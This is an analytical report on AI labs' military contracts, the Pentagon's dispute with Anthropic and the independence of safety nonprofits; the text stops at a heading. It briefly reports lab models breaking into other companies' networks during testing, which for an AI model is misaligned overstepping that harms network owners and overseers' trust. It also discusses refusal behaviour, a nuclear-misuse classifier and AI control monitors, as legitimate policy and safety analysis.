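OpenAI was the first frontier lab to change its rules on military use. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the policy without announcing the change on military use. The new version still banned harming people and developing or using weapons, but it no longer mentioned warfare, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

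OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules, and gave as an example its work with DARPA to encourage new tools for protecting the open-source software that industry and critical infrastructure depend on. OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that it "was not clear" whether its ban on military use allowed this work. The doubt was reasonable, but a one-line exception for cyber defence would have settled it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that a rule aimed only at weapons could leave OpenAI free to support military operations in other ways.

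In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril to protect American forces and territory from drones. They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats to help "detect, assess and respond" to attacks as they happened, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). OpenAI's earlier policy probably would not have allowed this work, even though shooting down drones is defensive.

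Meta and Anthropic had each opened their models to defence users the month before. Meta offered Llama, its family of open models, to US defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) gave examples of possible uses, from helping technicians repair aircraft to planning operations and finding an adversary's weak points. The contractor Scale AI called its adapted version Defense Llama, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. A contractor can run an open model on its own machines, so Meta has little way to check how soldiers use it.

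In September 2025 Meta extended its offer of Llama to key US allies. It is also developing wearable devices with Anduril to give soldiers better "perception and decision-making", according to Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025). Developing products for the battlefield goes well beyond letting other companies adapt a model.

Under a partnership announced in November 2024, Anthropic made Claude available to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, a data analytics company with long experience of classified work. The agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud, in a system accredited for secret information. Anthropic and Palantir said Claude would process large amounts of data, spot patterns, and help officials decide quickly while leaving the decisions to them. Anthropic later built separate models,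 called Claude Gov, for national security customers.

In 2018, Google promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed both promises in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). *Responsible AI*, the Google post that introduced the new principles, doesn't mention the old promises. In it, Google commits to following widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to considering whether each project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. Staff or outsiders could have checked fairly easily whether Google was following the old rule, but the new one depends on how Google weighs the benefits, which outsiders rarely see.

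### The $200 million agreements

OpenAI signed the first of the Pentagon's four large prototype agreements in June 2025. In July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced that agreement again, along with new awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, and planned to use them in combat, intelligence and office work (CDAO, 2025).

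OpenAI described its agreement in milder terms than the Pentagon did. OpenAI (2025) wrote about transforming administrative work, and its examples were health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. The Pentagon's notice covered "warfighting and enterprise domains", and Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) mentioned frontline operations as well as back-office business. Both descriptions can be accurate, since OpenAI was choosing examples from a broader agreement. But anyone who read only OpenAI's announcement would not have learned that the agreement extended to combat.

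By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had committed just under $2 million under OpenAI's agreement, or 1% of the ceiling, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*. The same record shows that the agreement was extended to June 2027, so the total may have grown since.

In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in cyberspace, awarded OpenAI $3.5 million for a year of "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. Hardly anyone noticed, partly because other transaction agreements don't appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site, as Poulson explained in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Press coverage is therefore a poor guide to how many contracts a lab has.

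Anthropic described its agreement as two years of prototype work, in which it would build prototypes adapted to Pentagon data, help defence experts anticipate hostile uses of AI, and exchange technical findings with the military. It presented this as an extension of its safety work, saying it builds its systems to be "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" because the stakes in government are high. But those words describe the product Anthropic was offering, and none of the planned work is research into making models more interpretable or steerable.

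By March 2026 the Pentagon was using the pilot to analyse imagery and other intelligence data, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It was also using Claude much more widely through Palantir, and Claude was in use during the war with Iran.

### Onto the classified networks

In January 2026 the Pentagon's new AI strategy called for contracts that permit "any lawful use", with no supplier limits beyond the law, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Anthropic refused, which led to a public break with the Pentagon. OpenAI signed a classified-network deal on 27 February.

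OpenAI published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says three uses remain prohibited: mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

The published clause on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's summary of it. Under the clause, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause doesn't forbid the use where none of these requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing, even if the government later relaxes them. The published excerpt gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which supports that reading, but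 it contains no general statement that the other rules apply as they stood at signing.

OpenAI relies on technical barriers as well as the contract. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps control of its safety filters, and has security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon, which the deal doesn't provide. This makes it harder to use the models in such weapons, but it wouldn't stop an officer from asking a cloud model to help pick targets. None of OpenAI's three limits clearly excludes that use as long as a person makes the decision.

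Three days after signing, OpenAI announced extra wording that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services. Poulson pointed out that OpenAI had an active contract with Cyber Command at the time. Cyber Command has shared a chief with the NSA, but it is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't strictly contradict OpenAI's statement. However, the contract does show that the assurance covered less of the military's secret work than a reader might have assumed.

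Google and xAI reached their own follow-up agreements, and the Pentagon announced its wider set of deals in May. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that those deals put the companies' systems on networks that carry information up to the secret level. At the time, the Pentagon said that 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its main AI platform, in five months.

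OpenAI revised its position again in July 2026, when it published *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* and a set of principles that it called "an evolution in our approach" to national security and law enforcement. It cited changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the threats that countries face. OpenAI now also offers to help the institutions that oversee security agencies. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* argues that small teams using paper-era methods can't review systems that work at machine speed. The offer is sensible, although OpenAI would then be supplying the agencies while also teaching the people who oversee them.

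### What the contract papers list

In September 2026 a lawsuit under the US freedom of information law gave the public its first detailed view of the four 2025 agreements. The news site The Intercept brought the case with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described the main promises, which cover research, deployment and advice.

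| Promise | Labs | Kind of work | Is it safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes for uses such as fighting, intelligence and logistics | All four | Research and development | No; the aim is military advantage |
| Use of the Pentagon's test data and briefings on its missions | All four | Research and development | Partly, if the tests look for failures |
| Testing and refinement of models for national security | OpenAI | Research and development | Unclear; final text redacted |
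| Engineers placed with military units | OpenAI | Deployment | No |
| Briefings on models and feedback on Pentagon AI strategy | All four | Advice | No |
| Tabletop exercises | All four | Advice | Possibly, depending on the scenario |
| Risk forecasting and "threat ideation" | All four | Advice | Closest to it, but no promise of experiments |
| Seminars on "responsible AI" | Google | Advice | No; this is training |

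A lab can't easily tell how its model performs on military work without examples of that work. Under the agreements, the Pentagon can give the companies sets of test questions for its own uses, as well as briefings on operations and threats. In return, the companies tell the Pentagon how their models perform and what they expect AI to do next. The stated aim is to keep improving the models in areas including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". A test that catches a model misreading a satellite image would make the system both safer and more useful to the military, but the contract language is mostly about military usefulness.

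Under the agreements, engineers and policy experts from all four labs join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an imagined crisis. For risk forecasting, the labs predict what dangers their own next models might bring, so that the military can prepare for them. Safety teams at the labs already do similar forecasting, but under these agreements it is a service to a customer. The Intercept described no requirement that a lab publish the results or change a model because of them.

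Of these deals, OpenAI's amendment of 27 February brings a lab closest to military operations. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help staff install and use the system. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which run operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. OpenAI has said publicly that engineers with security clearances will help the government, with safety and alignment researchers "in the loop" to improve the systems over time. Those researchers are the closest any of the deals comes to a safety team, but they would oversee a live system and might not be free to publish what they learned.

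Gaps in the papers limit what anyone can conclude from them. The government redacted the tasks it later added to the agreements, and the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' classified-network agreements, so its absence doesn't show that they accepted weaker oversight. The status of some pages is also disputed. The Pentagon and OpenAI say that a version containing a request for models that rarely refuse requests was only a draft, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

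On the evidence so far, the four agreements include some testing and forecasting that overlap with safety work, but no visible commitment to research on interpretability, control or alignment. The Pentagon is asking universities for interpretability and control research through AI Forge. A safety nonprofit that joined an AI Forge project would therefore do quite different work from the labs, even though the Pentagon would pay for both.

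### Two cases that are closer to safety research

Anthropic's clearest safety work with a weapons agency is outside the Pentagon agreements. In August 2025, the company announced a tool for spotting attempts to use Claude for help with nuclear weapons. Its partner was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile (Salem, 2025, *NNSA teams up with AI company*).

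The tool is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into types. For example, it has to distinguish a student's question about reactors from a request for help with a bomb. Anthropic needed the government's help because the experts who know which questions are worrying work with secret information that a company doesn't have. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, and the team wrote more than 300 artificial prompts to test the classifier without using real customers' conversations. NNSA then checked the classifier's judgments, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

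Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. Real traffic is harder because nearly all questions about nuclear subjects are innocent, so even a low rate of false alarms could flag many harmless users. Anthropic now uses the classifier on Claude's traffic and says the early results are good. It also planned to share the method with other labs through the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

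Anthropic's project with NNSA is the best example of safety research done jointly by a lab and a weapons agency. NNSA supplied knowledge that no civilian funder could have, the result makes a public product harder to misuse, and other companies can copy it. The project is weaker evidence about whether labs would accept military money, because Anthropic describes it as a partnership and NNSA's known contribution was expertise.

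The second case is a research project that never started. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make AI more reliable for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. He said this during a public quarrel and didn't describe the proposed research or its cost, so it is hard to know how serious the offer was or why the Pentagon didn't accept it.

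Even so, the offer shows the limits of Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons. Amodei objected that today's models are too unreliable and that proper oversight doesn't yet exist, but he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The research he offered would be safety research by any ordinary definition, since it would study when a model fails and how to prevent it. If it succeeded, it would also remove one of Anthropic's reasons for refusing to supply the weapons.

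### The labs' reasons

Most of the labs argue that democracies should lead in AI and that their armed forces need it because rivals will have it. OpenAI made this argument in October 2024, when it set out its approach to national security (OpenAI, 2024). It said democracies should lead, "guided by values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights" (quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach*). Google published nearly the same sentence in a post four months later, with "equality" in place of "fairness". Anthropic said in 2025 that democracies need to keep their technological lead to guard against misuse by authoritarian governments.

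Nick Clegg of Meta argued that the world will adopt an open AI standard whether or not the United States takes part, and that an American one would be better than a Chinese one. OpenAI said it had signed in February partly to calm relations between the Pentagon and the labs, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. In a discussion recorded in Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic argued that nobody had thought enough about how AI agents might be used in war, and that labs and the military should work on it together. xAI has said much less and, like Google and Anthropic, didn't answer The Intercept's questions about its contract.

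The argument about rivals is a fair reason for a democracy to want good military AI, but it isn't enough for a company to decide which uses to allow. OpenAI and Anthropic started from much the same premise and reached different conclusions about contract terms. The argument also justifies a lab advising on military strategy or placing engineers with commands only if the military would use AI worse without them. That may well be true, since the people who built a model usually know its weaknesses best.

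Direct income from these agreements is probably too small to be the main attraction. Even if the Pentagon paid each lab the full $200 million over two years, that would be $100 million a year. An investor put Anthropic's yearly revenue at $19 billion in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Poulson cited, so the agreement would bring in about 0.5% of that. Later production contracts could be worth far more, and a company that helps write the Pentagon's AI strategy is well placed to win them.

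### Should a lab judge its own risks?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects most strongly to the risk forecasting. She told The Intercept that the labs have a conflict of interest in reporting on the dangers of their own products. She thinks their forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She called it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let companies settle questions of risk when lives depend on the answer.

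When the Pentagon announced the awards in 2025, Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that military and other safety-critical systems have traditionally needed an independent assessment to back up a supplier's claims. She doubted that the Pentagon had left enough time for one. The Pentagon had also recently halved the office that oversees its operational testing. When reporters asked CDAO how it had vetted the four labs' models, an official replied by describing the purpose of the awards, and DefenseScoop judged that CDAO was not being fully transparent.

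The labs can partly answer this criticism because they know things about unreleased models that nobody else does, and a forecast made without that knowledge would miss a good deal. The agreements also describe the forecasts as help for the Pentagon and don't say they replace its own tests. Khlaaf questioned the labs' fitness to design safeguards, citing recent cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks during testing. But the public learned of those cases partly because the labs disclosed them, which suggests the labs' reports can include facts that embarrass them.

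Her point about the conflict of interest holds even for someone who takes existential risk more seriously than she does. A lab may lose a sale if it forecasts a serious danger in its next model, but gain one if it forecasts a danger from China. The military can use a lab's knowledge without letting the lab make the final decision, provided somebody else tests the model and can report that it isn't ready.

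After delivering a model, a lab may know little about how the military uses it in war. US Central Command used Anthropic's models in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. A forecast written before deployment can't replace that knowledge. An outside assessor would need records of how the military had used the model, which the Pentagon would have to agree to provide.

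## Can an organisation take military money and stay independent?

An outside assessor of military AI would need funding, and the Pentagon is the obvious source. Pentagon money could undermine an organisation's independence in two ways. The funder might change what the organisation does or says, or outsiders might stop trusting its findings even if the funder had changed nothing. The best evidence of the funder's power comes from Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and has been in court over the consequences since March.

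### The terms Anthropic refused

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that by January 2026 the company's rules allowed military customers to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The rules still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used its models. The Pentagon had accepted both bans for some time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

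In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He doubted Claude's reliability in weapons, and he argued that AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that lawmakers hadn't foreseen. If he was right, some of that surveillance could be legal, and a promise to stay within the law would not prevent it.

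Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February. An Anthropic executive gave the following account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

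Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed the formal designation, which bars a supplier's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them. The next morning Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close".

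Anthropic kept both limits despite pressure from the Pentagon, but it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That is many times the $200 million ceiling on the 2025 agreement it lost. An organisation considering military money may therefore have more to lose in a dispute than the funding itself.

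### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The older one, known as section 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, while Lin heard the section 3252 case in California.

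Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising the government's views on AI, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also found that it had denied Anthropic a proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced the measures.

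In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered no rebuttal. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust in the company. She also noted that officials kept discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model. According to news reports she cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in April.

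The D.C. Circuit had been more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

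On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 act. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean little more than skilfully controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under those definitions, a supplier can count as a risk without having a bad motive. CCIA is a technology trade group that joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but its account of the definitions matches the ruling.

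Katsas also answered the argument that Anthropic can't interfere with a deployed model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary on an AI news site, he said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. This is a fair point, but it applies to every frontier lab, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic was more dangerous than OpenAI or Google, unless its refusal to accept the clause is itself the evidence.

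The different definitions explain part of the disagreement between the courts. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI. That is a plausible reason for removing Claude from military systems, the only measure before his court, but it doesn't explain well why the Pentagon told every defence contractor to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. In his memo, Michael also counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it. Lin was considering all the measures, and on that wider question the evidence favours her.

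Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former officials from both parties' administrations, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, filed a brief in support. They warned that the ruling will govern the Pentagon's dealings with every contractor because no other court can revisit it (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

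The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Until then, the designation under the 2018 act stands. Huamani (2026) explained in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

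### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not be able to forbid a lawful military operation, because elected leaders and their officers answer for military decisions and a software company doesn't. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief on the Pentagon's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty an officer faces when the supplier of an essential system keeps some control over its lawful uses.

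Two incidents made this worry more concrete. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connected this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to stop it.

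Katsas also described the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. The concern has some basis, because the D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Lin looked at one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military instead uses Claude Gov, whose monitoring records risk scores but can't block anything.

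A buyer who worries that a model will refuse at a bad moment has good reason to choose another model, but much less reason to declare the seller a threat to national security. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued this at the hearing in May. He said the Pentagon could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the Pentagon's needs. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

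Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" in the 2018 act's definition meant deliberate, deceptive acts, because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic, by contrast, had written its limits into its contracts and argued for them openly. Henderson also warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

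Her warning bears most directly on independence. Before February 2026, a company that refused the Pentagon's terms could expect to lose a sale, but now it may also lose customers who have nothing to do with the military. Outsiders can therefore no longer assume that a supplier who accepts the "all lawful uses" clause does so freely. The agreement of OpenAI, Google and xAI doesn't prove that the threat worked, though, since they might well have accepted the clause anyway.

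### What OpenAI's negotiations achieved

OpenAI instead accepted "all lawful purposes" and negotiated its limits within that wording. Its published limit on autonomous weapons depends on existing rules, whereas Anthropic's would have applied whatever the law said. The Pentagon could therefore accept OpenAI's terms without giving a company any say over lawful operations. Critics think the terms achieve little for the same reason. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since he wrote the memo on the day the Pentagon dropped his company and OpenAI announced its deal.

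In September 2026, The Intercept obtained contract papers for OpenAI's prototype agreement. One version, labelled P00003, requires the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates".

An OpenAI spokesperson said the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, but OpenAI rejected it and the signed agreement doesn't contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase isn't in any active contract with the company.

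The Intercept had reasons to think otherwise. It had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, shows that OpenAI accepted a version called P00003. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said it wasn't the final version. The lawyer promised the correct one but gave no date.

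OpenAI's account is plausible. Both parties to the contract have denied the clause in specific terms, and the signed version would show if they were lying. But the Pentagon created doubt by releasing the wrong document, confirming it and then changing its story. The final contract would settle the matter. The later agreement covering classified networks can't, because the government redacted the entire corresponding section.

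If OpenAI is right, the episode is mildly encouraging for anyone negotiating with the Pentagon, because a supplier struck out a term it disliked and the Pentagon signed anyway. In both accounts, the Pentagon asked for the term. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked at OpenAI, took "minimal refusal" to mean few safeguards or none. The phrase also has a more innocent reading, since an analyst who studies enemy explosives needs a model that will discuss explosives, much as the disease agency needed one that would answer its questions. Because the phrase covers both readings, a company that signed it would be relying on the Pentagon to want only the innocent one.

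### Would a research grant bring the same pressure?

Most of the Anthropic dispute was about a product in live use. A safety nonprofit with a DARPA grant would usually deliver papers and code, and military operations would not depend on a paper as they might on a product. The 2018 act covers information technology products, not interpretability papers.

The difference is smaller if the nonprofit delivers working software. Suppose it builds a monitor that stops an AI agent from taking suspicious actions, a standard idea in AI control research. The monitor is designed to deny certain functions, and under the majority's reading the builder's good motives would not matter. A designation is unlikely, because the Pentagon would have to dislike what the monitor blocked and the nonprofit would have to refuse to change it. But the possibility is a reason to treat a prototype agreement as riskier than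 a grant for basic research.

The dispute did affect research funding in another way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that, after Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The agency had helped Anthropic build its classifier for nuclear questions, but the court record doesn't identify the projects that stopped, so the classifier may not have been among them. Still, the agency's teams had to stop work because of a dispute over contract terms that they had no part in.

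A safety nonprofit could easily find itself in the same position. Many safety experiments need a frontier model to study, and Claude is an obvious choice. The Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to write the ban on Anthropic's products into all current and future contracts with defence suppliers. A nonprofit working under such a contract would probably have had to stop using Claude mid-project. Hegseth's original announcement went further and, taken literally, would have made any military contractor choose between working for the Pentagon and doing any business with Anthropic. Lin ruled that announcement unlawful, but her final judgment came six months after it, half the length of an AI Forge project.

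The more ordinary pressure comes when a grant ends. The council that hears an AI Forge team's results also chooses the next projects, so a researcher who hopes for a second grant has a reason to soften an awkward conclusion, even if nobody at DARPA asks for it. The courts offer little protection against this pressure, because no researcher has a right to another grant and Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier.

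A recipient has some legal protection if officials punish it for what it says. Even the D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech. But Anthropic had unusually good evidence of retaliation, because the president and the head of the Pentagon had denounced it on social media. A programme manager who turns down a proposal leaves no such evidence, and can say that another proposal was better.

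A recipient's best protection is being able to do without the money. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon partly because the 2025 agreement was a small share of its business. Parts of the government also still wanted its product after the ban, as the interest in Mythos shows. A small nonprofit that got half its budget from DARPA would have neither advantage. Even if its staff held the same principles as Anthropic's, refusing could force it to close.

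### Would anyone trust a tester the military pays?

If the Pentagon hired a safety nonprofit to test the models it buys, there would be a good case for trusting the results. Like a house buyer who pays for a survey, the military has a strong interest in learning about a model's faults before it relies on the model in combat. METR bars gifts from employees of frontier companies because it assesses those companies, but money from a company's customer seems a smaller problem than money from the company itself.

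The Pentagon and outside cloud providers already do some of this testing. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operational use, they test it on prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. An outside nonprofit could add expertise and some independence from the officials who want the system in service.

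But a buyer doesn't always want an honest survey. By March 2026 the Pentagon's leaders had publicly called Claude a threat. Michael wrote that the risk had grown from "potentially manageable" to unacceptable during the contract talks. He cited the terms Anthropic insisted on, its behaviour in the press and its questions about an operation, but no new test result. If a nonprofit funded by the Pentagon had announced that month that Claude was unsafe, it would have seemed to be supplying the evidence its customer lacked. An announcement that OpenAI's models were safe would have looked just as convenient. Both findings might have been correct, but a reader outside the Pentagon would have had little reason to believe them.

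An evaluator hired by the Pentagon works for the Pentagon, not for the public. The Pentagon has every reason to ask whether a model will fail its own staff, but less reason to ask whether the model would too readily help an official track Americans. The evaluator could answer the first question honestly and thoroughly under a contract that never mentioned the second, and the public might take the result as a general certificate of safety.

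Trust should therefore depend on the finding as well as the funder. If a Pentagon-funded report found that a model the Pentagon had just bought didn't work, it would be very believable, because the Pentagon wouldn't have wanted that result. A report that the same model is safe needs more support, such as published tests that another group can repeat. If the tests are classified, outsiders have to take the evaluator's word for the results when the funding gives them the most reason to doubt it.

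The conflict is milder for a nonprofit that takes DARPA money to develop methods. Other researchers can test an interpretability tool themselves, whoever paid for it. METR has more to lose, since much of its value depends on people accepting its judgement of evidence they can't see. DARPA and the offices that buy AI answer to the same official, so if METR took Pentagon money, even for unrelated research, it would have to explain why its assessments of the Pentagon's suppliers were unaffected.

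### Does government money protect against other funders?

Refusing military money doesn't make a safety nonprofit independent, because it still relies on other funders, usually a few philanthropists and sometimes AI companies. A donor with strong views about AI can influence a field by choosing what to fund, and a nonprofit with one main donor may worry about renewal as much as any DARPA grantee. Private donors also face fewer legal limits, since the First Amendment restrains only the government, so a philanthropist can legally drop a group for criticising a friend's company.

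That is a reason to want several kinds of funder, as FAR.AI does. On this view, a DARPA grant gives a nonprofit more freedom to displease its other funders.

The sums now on offer are too small to have that effect at the larger nonprofits. About fifteen AI Forge projects at the first-round cap would match the one grant that Epoch AI received from Coefficient Giving in October, and a nonprofit would get only part of the money for each project. DARPA's money would not keep Epoch, FAR.AI or METR going if their main donors left.

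A small nonprofit that raises $1 million a year from one philanthropist and adds a $300,000 military subcontract would get 23% of its income from the subcontract. That money would help it cope if the philanthropist left, but losing the subcontract would also force layoffs.

The events of February 2026 also weaken the case for relying on several US agencies for funding. Within about a week of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department, the health department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several others had stopped using Anthropic's products or begun phasing them out, though none of them had been part of the Pentagon's dispute. A single presidential order could also affect every funder of a nonprofit supported by DARPA, CAISI and the National Science Foundation. A grant from UK AISI or the EU's AI Office would spread that risk better than another American one.

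## Does military funding pull research toward battlefield uses?

A safety nonprofit could keep its freedom to publish and still end up working on the Pentagon's problems instead of its own. This is mission drift, a gradual shift in an organisation's work from its purpose toward what its funder wants. There is fairly good evidence that military funders influence which questions researchers study and how they test their answers. There is weaker evidence that this influence turns the research into battlefield technology.

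### How drift would happen

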